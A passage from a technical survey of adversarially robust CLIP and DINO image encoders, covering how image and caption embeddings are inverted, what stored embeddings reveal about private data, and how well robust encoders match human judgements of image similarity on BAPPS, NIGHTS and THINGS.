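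Using a different CLIP model as the judge helps, because a pattern that fools one model may not fool another. In the CLIPDraw test without augmented views, ordinary CLIP's drawings did no better than chance with either judge. These drawings did not easily fool the judges, so the large gap between ordinary CLIP and CLIPAG in this test is fairly trustworthy.

The scores are less reliable for comparing pictures that all show something recognisable. Among the four CLIP-JEM encoders, ViT-B/32 had by far the worst FID and the highest CLIPSIM. CLIPSIM was also computed with a ViT-B/32, possibly the same OpenAI model that the CLIP-JEM encoder started from. CLIPAG with augmented views also had a higher CLIPSIM but a much worse FID than CLIP-JEM of the same size. Ganz and Elad say this is because the views lead to unrealistic images that match the text very closely.

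CLIP models also share weaknesses unrelated to small perturbations. A picture with the word "fiesta" written across it would probably score well with any of them, and one correct word may be enough to pick out the right prompt from a list of 100. A scoring model that is largely insensitive to word order might also accept the big kitten chasing the small dog. CLIPAG's pixel-based images scored 36.8 on 100 COCO captions, against 33.4 for VQGAN with ordinary CLIP, but these shared weaknesses make the gap weak evidence of better images. Optimising pixels directly allows more ways to raise the score than using a generator does, including ways that make the picture worse.

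FID avoids the direct link to CLIP, but it relies on another neural network and penalises paintings. The question-answering model and object detector in T2I-CompBench are better for checking specific details. The most direct test would be to show people a picture and ask them to choose its caption from several, without telling them which encoder produced the picture. Neither the CLIPAG nor the CLIP-JEM evaluation included such a test.

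## Reconstructing images and captions from embeddings

Feature inversion adjusts a new image until its embedding matches that of a photograph. Generating an image from text works the same way, except that the target is the embedding of a caption. Inversion is a clearer test because the result can be compared with the original photograph. It also shows which images an encoder maps to the same embedding.

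### Inversion as an attack with a large radius

To invert the embedding of a photograph x, Croce and colleagues solve

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\left\|\frac{\phi(z+\delta)}{\|\phi(z+\delta)\|_2}-\frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\right\|_2^2,$$

where z is the starting image. Because both embeddings are scaled to length 1, minimising this distance maximises their cosine similarity. The photograph itself would be a perfect answer, but the optimiser has only its embedding.

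A targeted attack is the same problem with different settings. To make a picture of a cat pass for a dog, an attacker would set z to the cat picture, x to a photograph of a dog and ε to a small radius such as 3. For inversion, Croce and colleagues use the same grey start and radius of 100 as they did with captions, with starting noise of at most 8/255 per pixel value. A change of length 100, spread evenly over the image, moves each value by 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn a grey image into many photographs, but not those with very strong contrast.

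The large radius allows the optimiser to produce a recognisable picture but doesn't require it to. If faint noise can move a cat picture's embedding to a dog's, noise can probably also move a grey image's embedding to the photograph's. This happens with ordinary CLIP, where the result looks like noise although its embedding matches the photograph's almost perfectly. The gradient itself is mostly noise, and following it is enough to match the embedding. Small steps don't explain the result, since the initial step size is 200, the full width of the allowed region.

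If the encoder is robust, faint noise is not enough to move a grey image's embedding to the target. Suppose a perturbation of l2 length 3 can move any image's scaled embedding by at most 0.1. If the grey image's embedding has a similarity of 0.2 to the target, the two embeddings are 1.26 apart, and covering that distance takes at least 13 such perturbations. The final image must differ from the grey one by an l2 length of more than 36, which is a clearly visible change of about 24 steps on the 256-level scale for a typical pixel value.

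This argument has two gaps. First, as with generation from text, the limit may not hold for images that differ so much from photographs. Second, a change can be large without being meaningful, so the argument rules out faint noise but not strong noise.

Earlier work on ordinary classifiers dealt with the noise by penalizing unnatural-looking images. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reports that the reconstruction doesn't resemble a natural image without this penalty, and that it depends strongly on the random starting image. Engstrom and colleagues had found that robust classifiers reduce this dependence, but they showed only a few examples.

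### What the embedding gives back

Croce and colleagues used no such penalty. After 500 steps with the FARE and TeCoA versions of the ConvNeXt-B encoder, the reconstructions showed the original's subjects, colours and layout, and sometimes small details such as writing. The TeCoA reconstructions were slightly sharper. Those from a FARE-trained DINO were also recognisable, but often showed a pattern of squares, probably left by its vision transformer's patches.

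The ConvNeXt-B embedding has only 640 numbers, one for every 235 pixel values, so it cannot determine every pixel. Many images must share each embedding, and repeating the reconstruction from different random starts shows some of them. With the FARE encoder, the reconstructions had the same content and differed mainly by small shifts and left-right reversal. Croce and colleagues conclude that, as in human perception, the encoder captures the meaning of an image and discards other aspects. The comparison with people fits small shifts better than reversal, since people readily notice mirrored writing. The runs also find only images that the optimiser can reach from grey, so quite different images may have the same embedding.

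Reconstructions from photographs looked more realistic than images that Croce and colleagues generated from captions with the same encoder. The researchers suggest that the "modality gap" explains the difference. CLIP's image and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions, so there may be no natural image whose embedding is very close to a caption's. For a photograph's embedding, there is always at least one natural image that produces it, the photograph itself.

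### Scoring the reconstructions with other encoders

As with images generated from captions, the encoder's own score does not measure a reconstruction's quality. Croce and colleagues therefore reconstructed 100 COCO photographs with each of five encoders, and used all five to measure each reconstruction's similarity to the original. The CLIP models are ConvNeXt-B and the DINO models are ViT-B/16.

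| Reconstructed with | Judge: CLIP | Judge: TeCoA | Judge: FARE | Judge: DINO | Judge: DINO with FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| CLIP with FARE | 0.70 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary DINO | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| DINO with FARE | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

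Ordinary CLIP's reconstructions, which look like noise, score 0.99 under ordinary CLIP and 0.07 under DINO. The FARE encoder's reconstructions score 1.00 under the FARE encoder, 0.70 under ordinary CLIP and 0.43 under DINO. DINO is the most useful of these models for evaluating CLIP reconstructions, because it has a different architecture and was trained without captions. Ordinary CLIP is less independent, since FARE trained its encoder to reproduce ordinary CLIP's embeddings. Scoring DINO reconstructions with ordinary CLIP gives a similar result, with 0.26 for ordinary DINO and 0.52 for the FARE-trained DINO.

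Scores are comparable only within a column. For example, ordinary CLIP's reconstructions are noise but score 0.64 under the TeCoA encoder, the same score that TeCoA's recognisable reconstructions get under ordinary CLIP. Without knowing how each scoring model rates two unrelated photographs, one can't say how good 0.43 is. The order of similar encoders can also depend on the scoring model. FARE's reconstructions do better than TeCoA's under ordinary CLIP but worse under both DINO models. The DINO results agree with the impression that TeCoA's reconstructions are sharper.

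Croce and colleagues say that the scores align with human perception, but they had no human raters and relied on their own view of example images. The difference between noise and a picture is obvious in those images. Raters would be more useful for the finer question of how much of a photograph survives. They could look at a reconstruction and try to pick its original from several photographs of similar scenes.

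### LEAF: a robust text encoder

All the encoders so far kept CLIP's original text encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* asks whether robustness also makes text embeddings easier to invert, using a method called LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning). LEAF does for text what FARE does for images. It trains a copy ψ of the text encoder to keep a misspelled caption's embedding close to the original encoder's embedding of the correct caption:

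$$\min_{\psi}\sum_i\max_{t':\,d_{\mathrm{Lev}}(t_i,t')\le k}\left\|\psi(t')-\psi_{\mathrm{Org}}(t_i)\right\|_2^2.$$

The Levenshtein distance $d_{\mathrm{Lev}}$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Training used k = 1, so the attacker could change one character.

PGD does not work on captions, because a letter can't change by a small fraction. Trying every one-character change is too slow, because a 50-character caption has 101 places for a change, counting the gaps between characters and at both ends, and an alphabet of 100 symbols makes about 10,000 variants. LEAF's attack instead picks 50 places at random, puts a space in each in turn, and keeps the place where the space moves the embedding furthest. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest. This takes 100 embeddings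 per caption, whatever its length, and the encoder can process them in two large groups. Attacking a batch of 128 sentences took 3.2 seconds, compared with 15.2 for the fastest version of Charmer, an earlier attack, and encoders trained with the two attacks were about equally robust.

Changing one letter can also change what a caption means. An unrestricted attack turned "bear" into "beer" and "stop" into "shop", and an encoder that ignored such changes would be wrong. LEAF therefore accepts a change only if it reduces the number of English words in the caption, so nearly every accepted change is a typing error. When *Robustness in Both Domains* combined the text encoder with a FARE image encoder, clean accuracy on ImageNet was 74.7% with the original text encoder, 72.6% after restricted training and 65.5% after unrestricted training. Accuracy at sorting news stories into four topics under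 a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to 63.2% with the restriction.

### Recovering the words of a caption

Text embedding inversion starts from random tokens (words or word fragments) and searches for a text whose embedding matches the target. *Robustness in Both Domains* used Wen and colleagues' method for finding prompts. This method keeps an adjustable vector for each token, rounds the vectors to real tokens to compute the similarity to the target, and uses the resulting gradient to adjust the vectors. The table gives the results after 3,000 steps for 100 COCO captions. Word and token recovery are the percentages of the original caption's words and tokens that appear anywhere in the reconstruction. BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100, also rewards correct word order.

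| Text encoder | Version | Similarity | Words recovered | Tokens recovered | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | Ordinary | 0.89 | 34.4% | 38.9% | 8.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | LEAF | 0.95 | 46.4% | 52.0% | 12.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | Ordinary | 0.86 | 33.5% | 34.1% | 8.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | LEAF | 0.93 | 49.0% | 50.3% | 13.7 |
| ViT-g/14 | Ordinary | 0.94 | 43.7% | 48.1% | 5.6 |
| ViT-g/14 | LEAF | 0.96 | 54.8% | 60.6% | 12.2 |

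LEAF raised word recovery by 11 to 16 points at every model size. In one respect this is better evidence than the image table, because it compares the reconstruction with the actual caption without using a neural network to judge the match. However, the measure doesn't penalise extra words, so it can overstate accuracy. For a caption about a cat between two cars in a parking lot, the robust ViT-H/14 gave "cat between two ?four cars docked paved parking lot", which contains most of the right words but also a wrong number.

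The low BLEU scores show that even the robust encoders lose most of the word order. *Robustness in Both Domains* suggests that this is because CLIP encodes word order poorly, which also produced the big kitten chasing the small dog. Word recovery with LEAF rises with model size. But the ViT-L/14 is OpenAI's model, while the two larger ones were trained on LAION-2B, so the difference may be due as much to data as to size.

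Ordinary encoders fail differently on text and on images. With images, the optimiser reached a similarity of 0.99 but produced nonsense. With text, it got closer to the target using the robust encoder than using the ordinary one. There are apparently fewer ways to match an embedding with random strings of tokens than with pixels, and LEAF seems to help mainly by making the gradient a better guide to which tokens to try. The similarities are weaker evidence for this than the word counts, because robust training may also move all captions' embeddings closer together.

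### Memorised people and paintings

Croce and colleagues say that CLIP memorised the famous people and paintings in their images during training. The images they generated from captions are better evidence for this than their reconstructions. A photograph's embedding can carry information about a face that wasn't in CLIP's training data, so a recognisable reconstruction doesn't show that CLIP memorised the face. A name doesn't describe a face, so if optimising towards a name produces the right face, the information must come from the model's parameters.

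Learning what a famous painting looks like is also different from storing a particular training image. The painting probably appears in many training photographs, and any good model of images and captions should learn its appearance. Storing a photograph of a private person that appears only once would be more worrying. *Captured by Captions* (2025) addresses this case with CLIPMem, which scores how strongly CLIP has memorised each training sample. Croce and colleagues generated images only of well-known subjects and did not compare them with individual training photographs, so their results give no evidence about private people.

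### Privacy of stored embeddings

Many search systems store embeddings instead of the original pictures or texts, partly because people believe the originals can't be recovered. That belief is harder to defend with a robust encoder, because anyone with the encoder's parameters and a stolen embedding can run 500 gradient steps and see roughly what was in the photograph, without training anything. The same procedure gives noise with ordinary CLIP, but this is poor protection because other attacks don't rely on CLIP's gradients.

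Another approach is to train a network to turn embeddings back into their sources. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, did this with text for three ordinary embedding models, none of them CLIP. One network makes a first guess at the text, and another corrects it up to five times by comparing the guess's embedding with the target embedding. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the method recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. The texts were only 60 to 80 characters long, and repetitive wording may have made the health instructions easier to recover. Training took about 62 hours on five GPUs. An attacker needs to be able to embed their own texts but doesn't need the embedding model's parameters.

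*TrustCLIP* (Athanasiou, Petrov et al., 2026) shows something similar for ordinary CLIP's image features, using IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets a diffusion model generate a picture from them. The reconstructions kept the layout, people's poses and expressions, and their apparent age and skin tone. This attack uses the vectors for all the image patches. For a 224-pixel image, a ViT-L/14 produces 256 of these vectors with 1,024 numbers each, which is more numbers than the image has pixel values. A single stored embedding contains much less. A diffusion model also fills gaps with plausible detail, so a convincing face in the reconstruction may not match the original. Plain pixel optimisation doesn't invent detail in this way, so legible writing in a robust encoder's reconstruction is good evidence that the embedding recorded the writing.

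*Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) recovers tags and written descriptions from single embeddings, including CLIP's, without reconstructing the image. CLIP's design makes some of this easy, since an attacker can compare a stolen image embedding with the embedding of a caption such as "a photo of a hospital room".

FARE may even make embeddings from ordinary CLIP easier to invert. It keeps a photograph's embedding near its original position, so an attacker could take an embedding from ordinary CLIP and optimise pixels to match it using the FARE encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* reports that, on 100 ImageNet photographs, the FARE version of ViT-L/14 placed a clean photograph about 5.8 units from its ordinary CLIP embedding, whereas a perturbation of 2/255 could move the ordinary CLIP embedding by about 28. The mismatch therefore looks small enough for the attack to be plausible,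 though these sources report no test of it. If the attack works, an organisation that used only the original model could still lose privacy when someone publishes a robust version.

Protecting embeddings properly means removing information from them. Athanasiou and colleagues add a small network after CLIP and train it to preserve performance on the intended task while worsening IP-Adapter's reconstructions. They also train a new attacker on the altered features, so the defence can't succeed merely by defeating the original one. Classification accuracy stayed within 0.5% of the unprotected model's, and the perceptual distance between originals and reconstructions rose by a factor of 2.5. The protected features still reveal what kind of scene a photograph shows, because the classifier needs that information.

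## Comparison with human judgements of image similarity

Similarity tests measure whether an encoder matches people's judgements of which existing images look alike, whereas feature inversion finds new images that the encoder treats as nearly identical to a photograph. Croce and colleagues found that, on two of three datasets, robust CLIP encoders matched human judgements clearly more often than the ordinary encoders they came from. This was unexpected because the training that makes encoders robust also lowers their accuracy at recognising objects.

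### What people were asked

In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test, a person sees a reference image and two others, and chooses which of the two is more similar to the reference. This avoids rating scales, which people use differently, but it does not specify what counts as similar. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle. The answer depends on whether participants compare colour or shape, which they can consciously choose.

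Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by building their dataset, BAPPS, from patches of 64 by 64 pixels, which contain little recognisable content. For most comparisons, they distorted a patch from a photograph in two ways and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which version was closer to the original. Some distortions were simple, such as noise, blur, colour shifts and JPEG compression, while others came from small neural networks. Other comparisons used the outputs of real programs for sharpening, enlarging or colouring images and for creating intermediate video frames.

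People took about three seconds per judgement. Each comparison has five judgements in the test set and two in the training set. As a check, Zhang and colleagues also ran a "just noticeable difference" test, in which people saw an original and a distorted patch for one second each and said whether they were the same. This question has a correct answer, so it leaves less room for personal choice.

*DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) was meant to cover differences that patches are too small to show, such as pose, viewpoint, layout and the number of objects. Its dataset, NIGHTS, consists of triplets of images of the same category, generated by Stable Diffusion from prompts such as "An image of a [category]". Repeated filtering kept only the triplets on which different people gave the same answer, which makes the labels reliable but removes the ambiguous cases. An encoder that agrees with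 people on 90% of NIGHTS would therefore probably agree with them less often on triplets chosen at random.

THINGS tests similarity between concepts. Participants see photographs of three different objects and pick the odd one out, which implies that the other two are more similar to each other than either is to the one picked (*Human alignment of neural network representations*, 2022). For a model, the odd one out is the image outside the most similar pair of embeddings. If the similarities are 0.8 for a dog and a wolf, 0.3 for the dog and a car, and 0.2 for the wolf and the car, the model picks the car.

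| | BAPPS | NIGHTS | THINGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Distorted or processed photograph patches | Images from Stable Diffusion | Photographs of 1,854 objects |
| Task | Pick the closer of two | Pick the closer of two | Pick the odd one out of three |
| Size | About 188,000 comparisons, 484,000 judgements | 20,019 triplets | 4.7 million judgements |
| Main kind of similarity | Colour, texture and sharpness | Pose, layout, colour, shape and number | Type of object |
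| Score from guessing | 50% | 50% | 33% |

The NIGHTS test set has 2,120 triplets (*DiffSim*, 2024). The THINGS judgements came from 12,340 people (*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision*, 2025). People disagree about many of the THINGS triplets, so even a perfect model couldn't match every answer. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) puts the highest achievable accuracy at about 67%.

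### LPIPS and DreamSim

The simplest measures of image similarity compare pixels one by one, and often disagree with people. Blurring a picture, for example, can change its appearance greatly while changing most pixel values only slightly. Zhang and colleagues showed that the internal activations of neural networks trained with or without labels match human judgements on BAPPS much better than the classic measures do. Networks with random weights did far worse than trained ones, so the advantage comes from what a network learns and not just from its architecture.

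Zhang and colleagues turned this finding into a metric called LPIPS. It runs both patches through a network, compares the activations at each position in several layers, and adds up the differences. It uses human judgements only to set the weight of each channel. When the researchers instead fitted a whole function directly to the judgements, it did not generalise well.

Fu and colleagues found that LPIPS and similar metrics miss differences in layout and pose. Embeddings from large models, including CLIP and DINO, matched human judgements more closely on NIGHTS. Their metric, DreamSim, combines the embeddings of two CLIP models and one DINO model, all fine-tuned on NIGHTS, and matches human choices on 96.2% of the test set.

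### From embeddings to a distance

An image encoder becomes a perceptual metric as soon as one defines a distance between its embeddings. Croce and colleagues use

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\sqrt{1-\cos(\phi(x_1),\phi(x_2))}.$$

Suppose the reference image has a similarity of 0.92 to the first candidate and 0.88 to the second. The distances are √0.08 = 0.283 and √0.12 = 0.346, so the encoder picks the first. If most people also picked the first, its choice counts as correct.

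The square root never changes which candidate is closer. It makes the distance satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. For three embeddings pointing at 0, 30 and 60 degrees, the distance without the square root is 0.13 between neighbours and 0.50 between the outer two, so going through the middle would be shorter than going directly. With the square root, the distances are 0.37 and 0.71, so the direct route is shorter.

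A 2AFC score depends only on which candidate the encoder places closer to the reference image. An encoder gets the same credit whether its two similarities are 0.92 and 0.88 or 0.92 and 0.10. High accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the encoder's distances match how different two images look to people.

### Results on NIGHTS and BAPPS

Croce and colleagues tested four CLIP encoders and two DINO encoders, none of them trained on human judgements. They fine-tuned the robust versions on ImageNet with FARE or TeCoA at an l-infinity radius of 4/255, except the robust ViT-L/14 encoders, which came from Schlarmann and colleagues. DINO has no text encoder, so it has no TeCoA version. The table gives the percentage of human choices that each encoder matched on unaltered images.

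| Encoder | NIGHTS, ordinary | NIGHTS, FARE | NIGHTS, TeCoA | BAPPS, ordinary | BAPPS, FARE | BAPPS, TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 87.2 | 90.6 | 92.3 | 68.2 | 74.0 | 74.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 85.1 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 69.1 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 85.1 | 90.6 | 91.9 | 68.3 | 74.1 | 74.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 89.1 | 65.6 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 90.2 | 90.9 | – | 71.5 | 74.4 | – |
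| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 85.7 | 88.4 | – | 67.2 | 73.5 | – |

Every robust version did better than its ordinary counterpart. TeCoA raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt-B on NIGHTS from 87.2% to 92.3%. The resulting model has one encoder and was not trained on human choices, but it also beat the 90.8% that DreamSim's three encoders reach before fine-tuning. LipSim, an earlier metric designed to resist attacks, scored at most 88.5% even though its training used NIGHTS.

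The smallest gain for CLIP on NIGHTS, 3.4 points, is about 72 triplets. This is too many to attribute to chance, even if the two encoders made their mistakes on entirely different triplets. DINO's gain of 0.7 points is about 15 triplets, which could be chance. Its gain of 2.9 points on BAPPS is more convincing because that test set has about 36,000 comparisons.

Ordinary DINO, though not robust, agrees with people on NIGHTS about as often as the FARE versions of CLIP do. Robust training therefore seems to correct a problem that is greater in CLIP and DINOv2 than in DINO.

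The robust encoders' BAPPS scores all fall between 73.2% and 74.4%, despite differences in architecture, size and training. The test set may explain this narrow range. When three people out of five prefer one patch, another five might well prefer the other, and no encoder can predict such answers reliably.

ViT-L/14 is the largest CLIP encoder in the table, but it has the lowest CLIP score in every column except one, where it ties with ViT-B/16. Fu and colleagues point to earlier evidence that as features improve for recognition, they eventually stop improving for perceptual similarity. *Human alignment of neural network representations* similarly found that making ImageNet models larger did not consistently bring them closer to human similarity judgements. But size may not be the cause here, because the ViT-L/14 is OpenAI's model, whereas the three smaller CLIP encoders were trained on LAION-2B.

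### Which comparisons improved

The BAPPS average hides large differences between types of distortion. The table shows the scores for ConvNeXt-B.

| Source of the altered patches | Ordinary | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple distortions, such as noise and blur | 78.5 | 79.3 | 78.6 |
| Small neural networks | 82.3 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| Enlarging low-resolution images | 67.3 | 75.0 | 75.8 |
| Colouring black-and-white images | 60.0 | 70.5 | 71.4 |
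| Removing blur from video | 55.3 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Creating intermediate video frames | 65.9 | 67.7 | 67.5 |

The gains are about 8 to 11 points for enlarging, colouring and deblurring, but less than one point for simple distortions. The two ViT-B encoders also hardly changed on simple distortions, by between −0.5 and +0.4 points, although higher scores were possible, since one of the DreamSim models scored 81.7%. ViT-L/14 improved on these distortions by 3.4 points with FARE and 4.5 with TeCoA, but it started from a lower score.

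Most of the gain for the smaller CLIP encoders therefore comes from images that a program generated or processed, and all the images in NIGHTS are also of this kind. These images may contain faint artefacts that people ignore but ordinary CLIP responds to. If so, robust training could help much more with generated images than with ordinary photographs.

The results on photographs fit this suspicion. On THINGS, ordinary ConvNeXt-B scored 50.7%, the FARE version 51.2% and the TeCoA version 48.1%. FARE's gain is too small to matter much. TeCoA scored best on NIGHTS but below ordinary CLIP on THINGS, perhaps because training on a fixed list of class names distorts the relations between different kinds of object. That problem would not show up on NIGHTS, because all the images in a triplet belong to the same category.

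Training on human judgements improves scores on THINGS far more than the half point gained with FARE. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* fitted a linear transformation of a vision model's embeddings to THINGS judgements and reached 61.7%. Other models trained to imitate the transformed embeddings improved by 21% to 74% relative to their original scores.

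Finding photographs of the same landmark also tests image similarity, but the correct answers depend on which landmark is shown, not on human judgements. Croce and colleagues scored how high each encoder ranked the correct photographs, from 0 to 100. For the medium-difficulty Paris images, ordinary ConvNeXt-B scored 74.6, the FARE version 64.1 and the TeCoA version 58.8. For Oxford, the scores were 44.7, 42.2 and 34.1. Each collection has only 70 query images, but the encoders rank in the same order in both. Robust training may have removed fine detail that distinguishes buildings.

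### Fine-tuning on human judgements

Croce and colleagues then trained the encoders on unperturbed NIGHTS images in two ways. One method keeps the encoder fixed and trains a small network on top of it. The other, LoRA, adjusts the whole encoder by adding a small trainable correction to its weight matrices. The table shows the results for ConvNeXt-B. The last column shows how the LoRA versions performed on BAPPS, which they were not trained on.

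| Version | NIGHTS, no tuning | NIGHTS, small network | NIGHTS, LoRA | BAPPS after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2 | 90.2 | 95.4 | 71.2 |
| FARE | 90.6 | 92.5 | 95.3 | 74.9 |
| TeCoA | 92.3 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 74.7 |

The robust versions kept a clear lead when the encoder was frozen. When the encoder was fine-tuned, their advantage on NIGHTS disappeared for ConvNeXt-B, but FARE still led by 0.5 points for ViT-B/32 and 1.2 points for ViT-B/16. The DreamSim ensemble scored 96.2%, still higher than any individual encoder.

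The ordinary encoder must therefore contain enough information to match human judgements on NIGHTS nearly as well as the robust encoders do, but it doesn't weight that information as people do until training adjusts the weighting. The saliency maps and generated images supported a similar conclusion.

On BAPPS, the robust versions still led the ordinary encoder by about 3.5 points after LoRA fine-tuning. Learning people's preferences about pose and layout did not give the ordinary encoder the full advantage that robust training gives on distorted patches.

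Fine-tuning also has drawbacks. It lowered the FARE encoder's score on the Paris landmarks from 64.1 to 57.8. All the fine-tuned DreamSim models scored below ordinary ConvNeXt-B on THINGS, with the ensemble at 47.5%. Croce and colleagues interpret the weaker retrieval results as overfitting to the 2AFC task. Judging similarity between two pictures of the same kind of thing may also require different weights than judging similarity between a dog and a wolf.

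Training an encoder on human choices does not make it robust. After LoRA fine-tuning, an ordinary ConvNeXt-B matched people on 95.4% of clean NIGHTS triplets but on none under attack at 4/255. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared human alignment with robustness across a large set of vision models and concluded that the relationship depends on the form of alignment. A high score on one similarity test is therefore a poor predictor of how an encoder will respond to an attack.

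### Possible explanations for the gain

Croce and colleagues hypothesize that robust training suppresses "non-robust" features, which small perturbations can change and which carry little meaning for people. The remaining features should correspond better to what people see. They also cite evidence that robust classifiers, like people, rely more on shape than on texture, but they do not establish what causes the closer match with human perception.

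This example shows how the suppression could work. Suppose the first two entries of an embedding describe an animal's pose and the third responds to a faint pattern in its fur. The reference is (1, 0, 1), candidate A is (1, 0, 0.2) and candidate B is (0.6, 0.6, 1). A has exactly the reference's pose, but its cosine similarity to the reference is 0.83 and B's is 0.86, so the encoder picks B. If training divides the third entry of all three embeddings by four, the similarities become 0.98 for A and 0.73 for B, and the encoder picks A.

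FARE's loss trains the new encoder to reproduce the original embeddings, so it is less obvious why FARE would shrink anything. An encoder that reproduced them perfectly on clean images would make the same choices as ordinary CLIP, so the improvement must come from imperfect reproduction. A plausible explanation is that the network can't recover a fragile feature's original value from every perturbed version of an image. The output that minimises the expected squared loss is then closer to the feature's average value, so the feature varies less between images and has less influence on their similarity.

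The preference for shape explains less of the evidence than the suppression of fragile features does. ConvNeXt-B's largest gain on BAPPS is on coloured images, where the candidates have nearly the same shapes and differ mainly in colour. Suppressing fragile features could help with these images, but a stronger preference for shape should not.

Extra training on ImageNet, rather than the perturbations, might also have caused the gain. For FARE, one can largely rule this out without an experiment. Training starts from an exact copy of the original encoder, so with unperturbed images the loss would already be zero and the encoder would not change.

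TeCoA is different because training on ImageNet's labels changes the encoder even without perturbations. Croce and colleagues did not include the control this calls for, an encoder trained with TeCoA's loss on clean photographs and then tested on NIGHTS and BAPPS. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) compares robust encoders with a CLIP model fine-tuned on clean images, but only on classification.

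The gains extend beyond ImageNet's categories. NIGHTS also contains images of categories from other datasets, and Croce and colleagues report these separately. TeCoA raised ConvNeXt-B's score by 4.9 points on the ImageNet categories and 5.3 on the others, while FARE raised it by 3.5 and 3.2. Knowing the classes better would not directly help a model compare images within a triplet, since all three share a category.

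The evidence also doesn't show that the perturbations must be adversarial. Random noise, slight blur or JPEG compression might train the encoder to ignore the same details. Fine-tuning with FARE's loss on images altered in these ways would test this, since the loss would not start at zero as it does on unaltered images. If the scores rose as much as with PGD, the benefit would come from ignoring fine detail in general rather than resisting attacks.

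One could test the suppression hypothesis more directly, without fine-tuning, by attacking many photographs, recording the directions in which ordinary CLIP's embeddings move most, and removing those directions before computing similarities. If the hypothesis is right, agreement with human judgements should rise. Training encoders at several radii would also show whether agreement keeps rising with robustness or peaks early, as happened in robust classifiers with the similarity between gradients and natural image changes.

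No one seems to have published an independent repeat of the CLIP comparison. Gong and colleagues' AFT encoders closely resemble FARE's, so it would be more informative to test CLIPAG and Delta-CLIP. Those two were trained on captioned web images instead of ImageNet photographs, so if they showed a similar gain, the result would be less likely to depend on fine-tuning with ImageNet.

### A harder test with robust classifiers

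On NIGHTS, an ordinary encoder and its robust version give the same answer for most triplets. With ConvNeXt-B and TeCoA, they can differ on at most about a fifth of them. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, deliberately looked for disagreements. They studied robust ImageNet classifiers, not CLIP, and asked people to name categories instead of judging similarity.

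Each image came from a search through the inputs of an image generator for a picture that two chosen classifiers confidently classified differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. The generator kept the images from turning into noise. The search used four classifiers trained at an l-infinity radius of 4/255 and produced 1,008 images. Sixty people took part, and each image was judged by ten of them, who chose between its two categories.

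The four classifiers matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average over all four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two classifiers being compared always gave opposite answers and each human choice therefore matched exactly one of them. An individual classifier could still have matched people's choices much more often. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of them.

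Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to create the images. On average, they agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these classifiers did not agree with participants significantly more often. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training does not directly specify where category boundaries should lie far from natural images.

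They did not test ordinary classifiers on these images, so their results don't show whether robust training helped. They cite earlier work on small images in which people tended to agree with the robust model when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Their own results are compatible with the gain Croce and colleagues found, since a model can move closer to human judgement and still be far from it.

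The same approach would suit CLIP. One could generate triplets on which an ordinary encoder and its FARE version select different candidates, then ask people to choose between them. Every triplet would provide evidence about the effect of robust training. Using unprocessed photographs as well as generated images would show whether the advantage depends on artefacts from image generators.

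## Perceptual metrics under attack

Robust training raised CLIP's agreement with people by a few points on unaltered images. The gain is far larger when an attacker can perturb the images, because an ordinary encoder's similarity judgements then become almost useless, while a robust encoder's often remain useful.

### What an attack on a metric does

An attack on a similarity metric succeeds when a change too small to matter to people alters which images the metric rates as alike. In 2AFC tests, Croce and colleagues perturb only the reference image, which shifts its similarity to both candidates at once. This resembles a realistic case in which someone alters an image before uploading it to a system whose stored images stay the same.

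If the reference has a similarity of 0.92 to one candidate and 0.88 to the other, the attacker only has to close a gap of 0.04 to change the metric's choice. Robust accuracy is the share of triplets on which the metric still picks the same candidate as people after the attack. It can fall below the 50% that random answers would score, and it reaches 0% if the attacker can control the metric's choice on every triplet.

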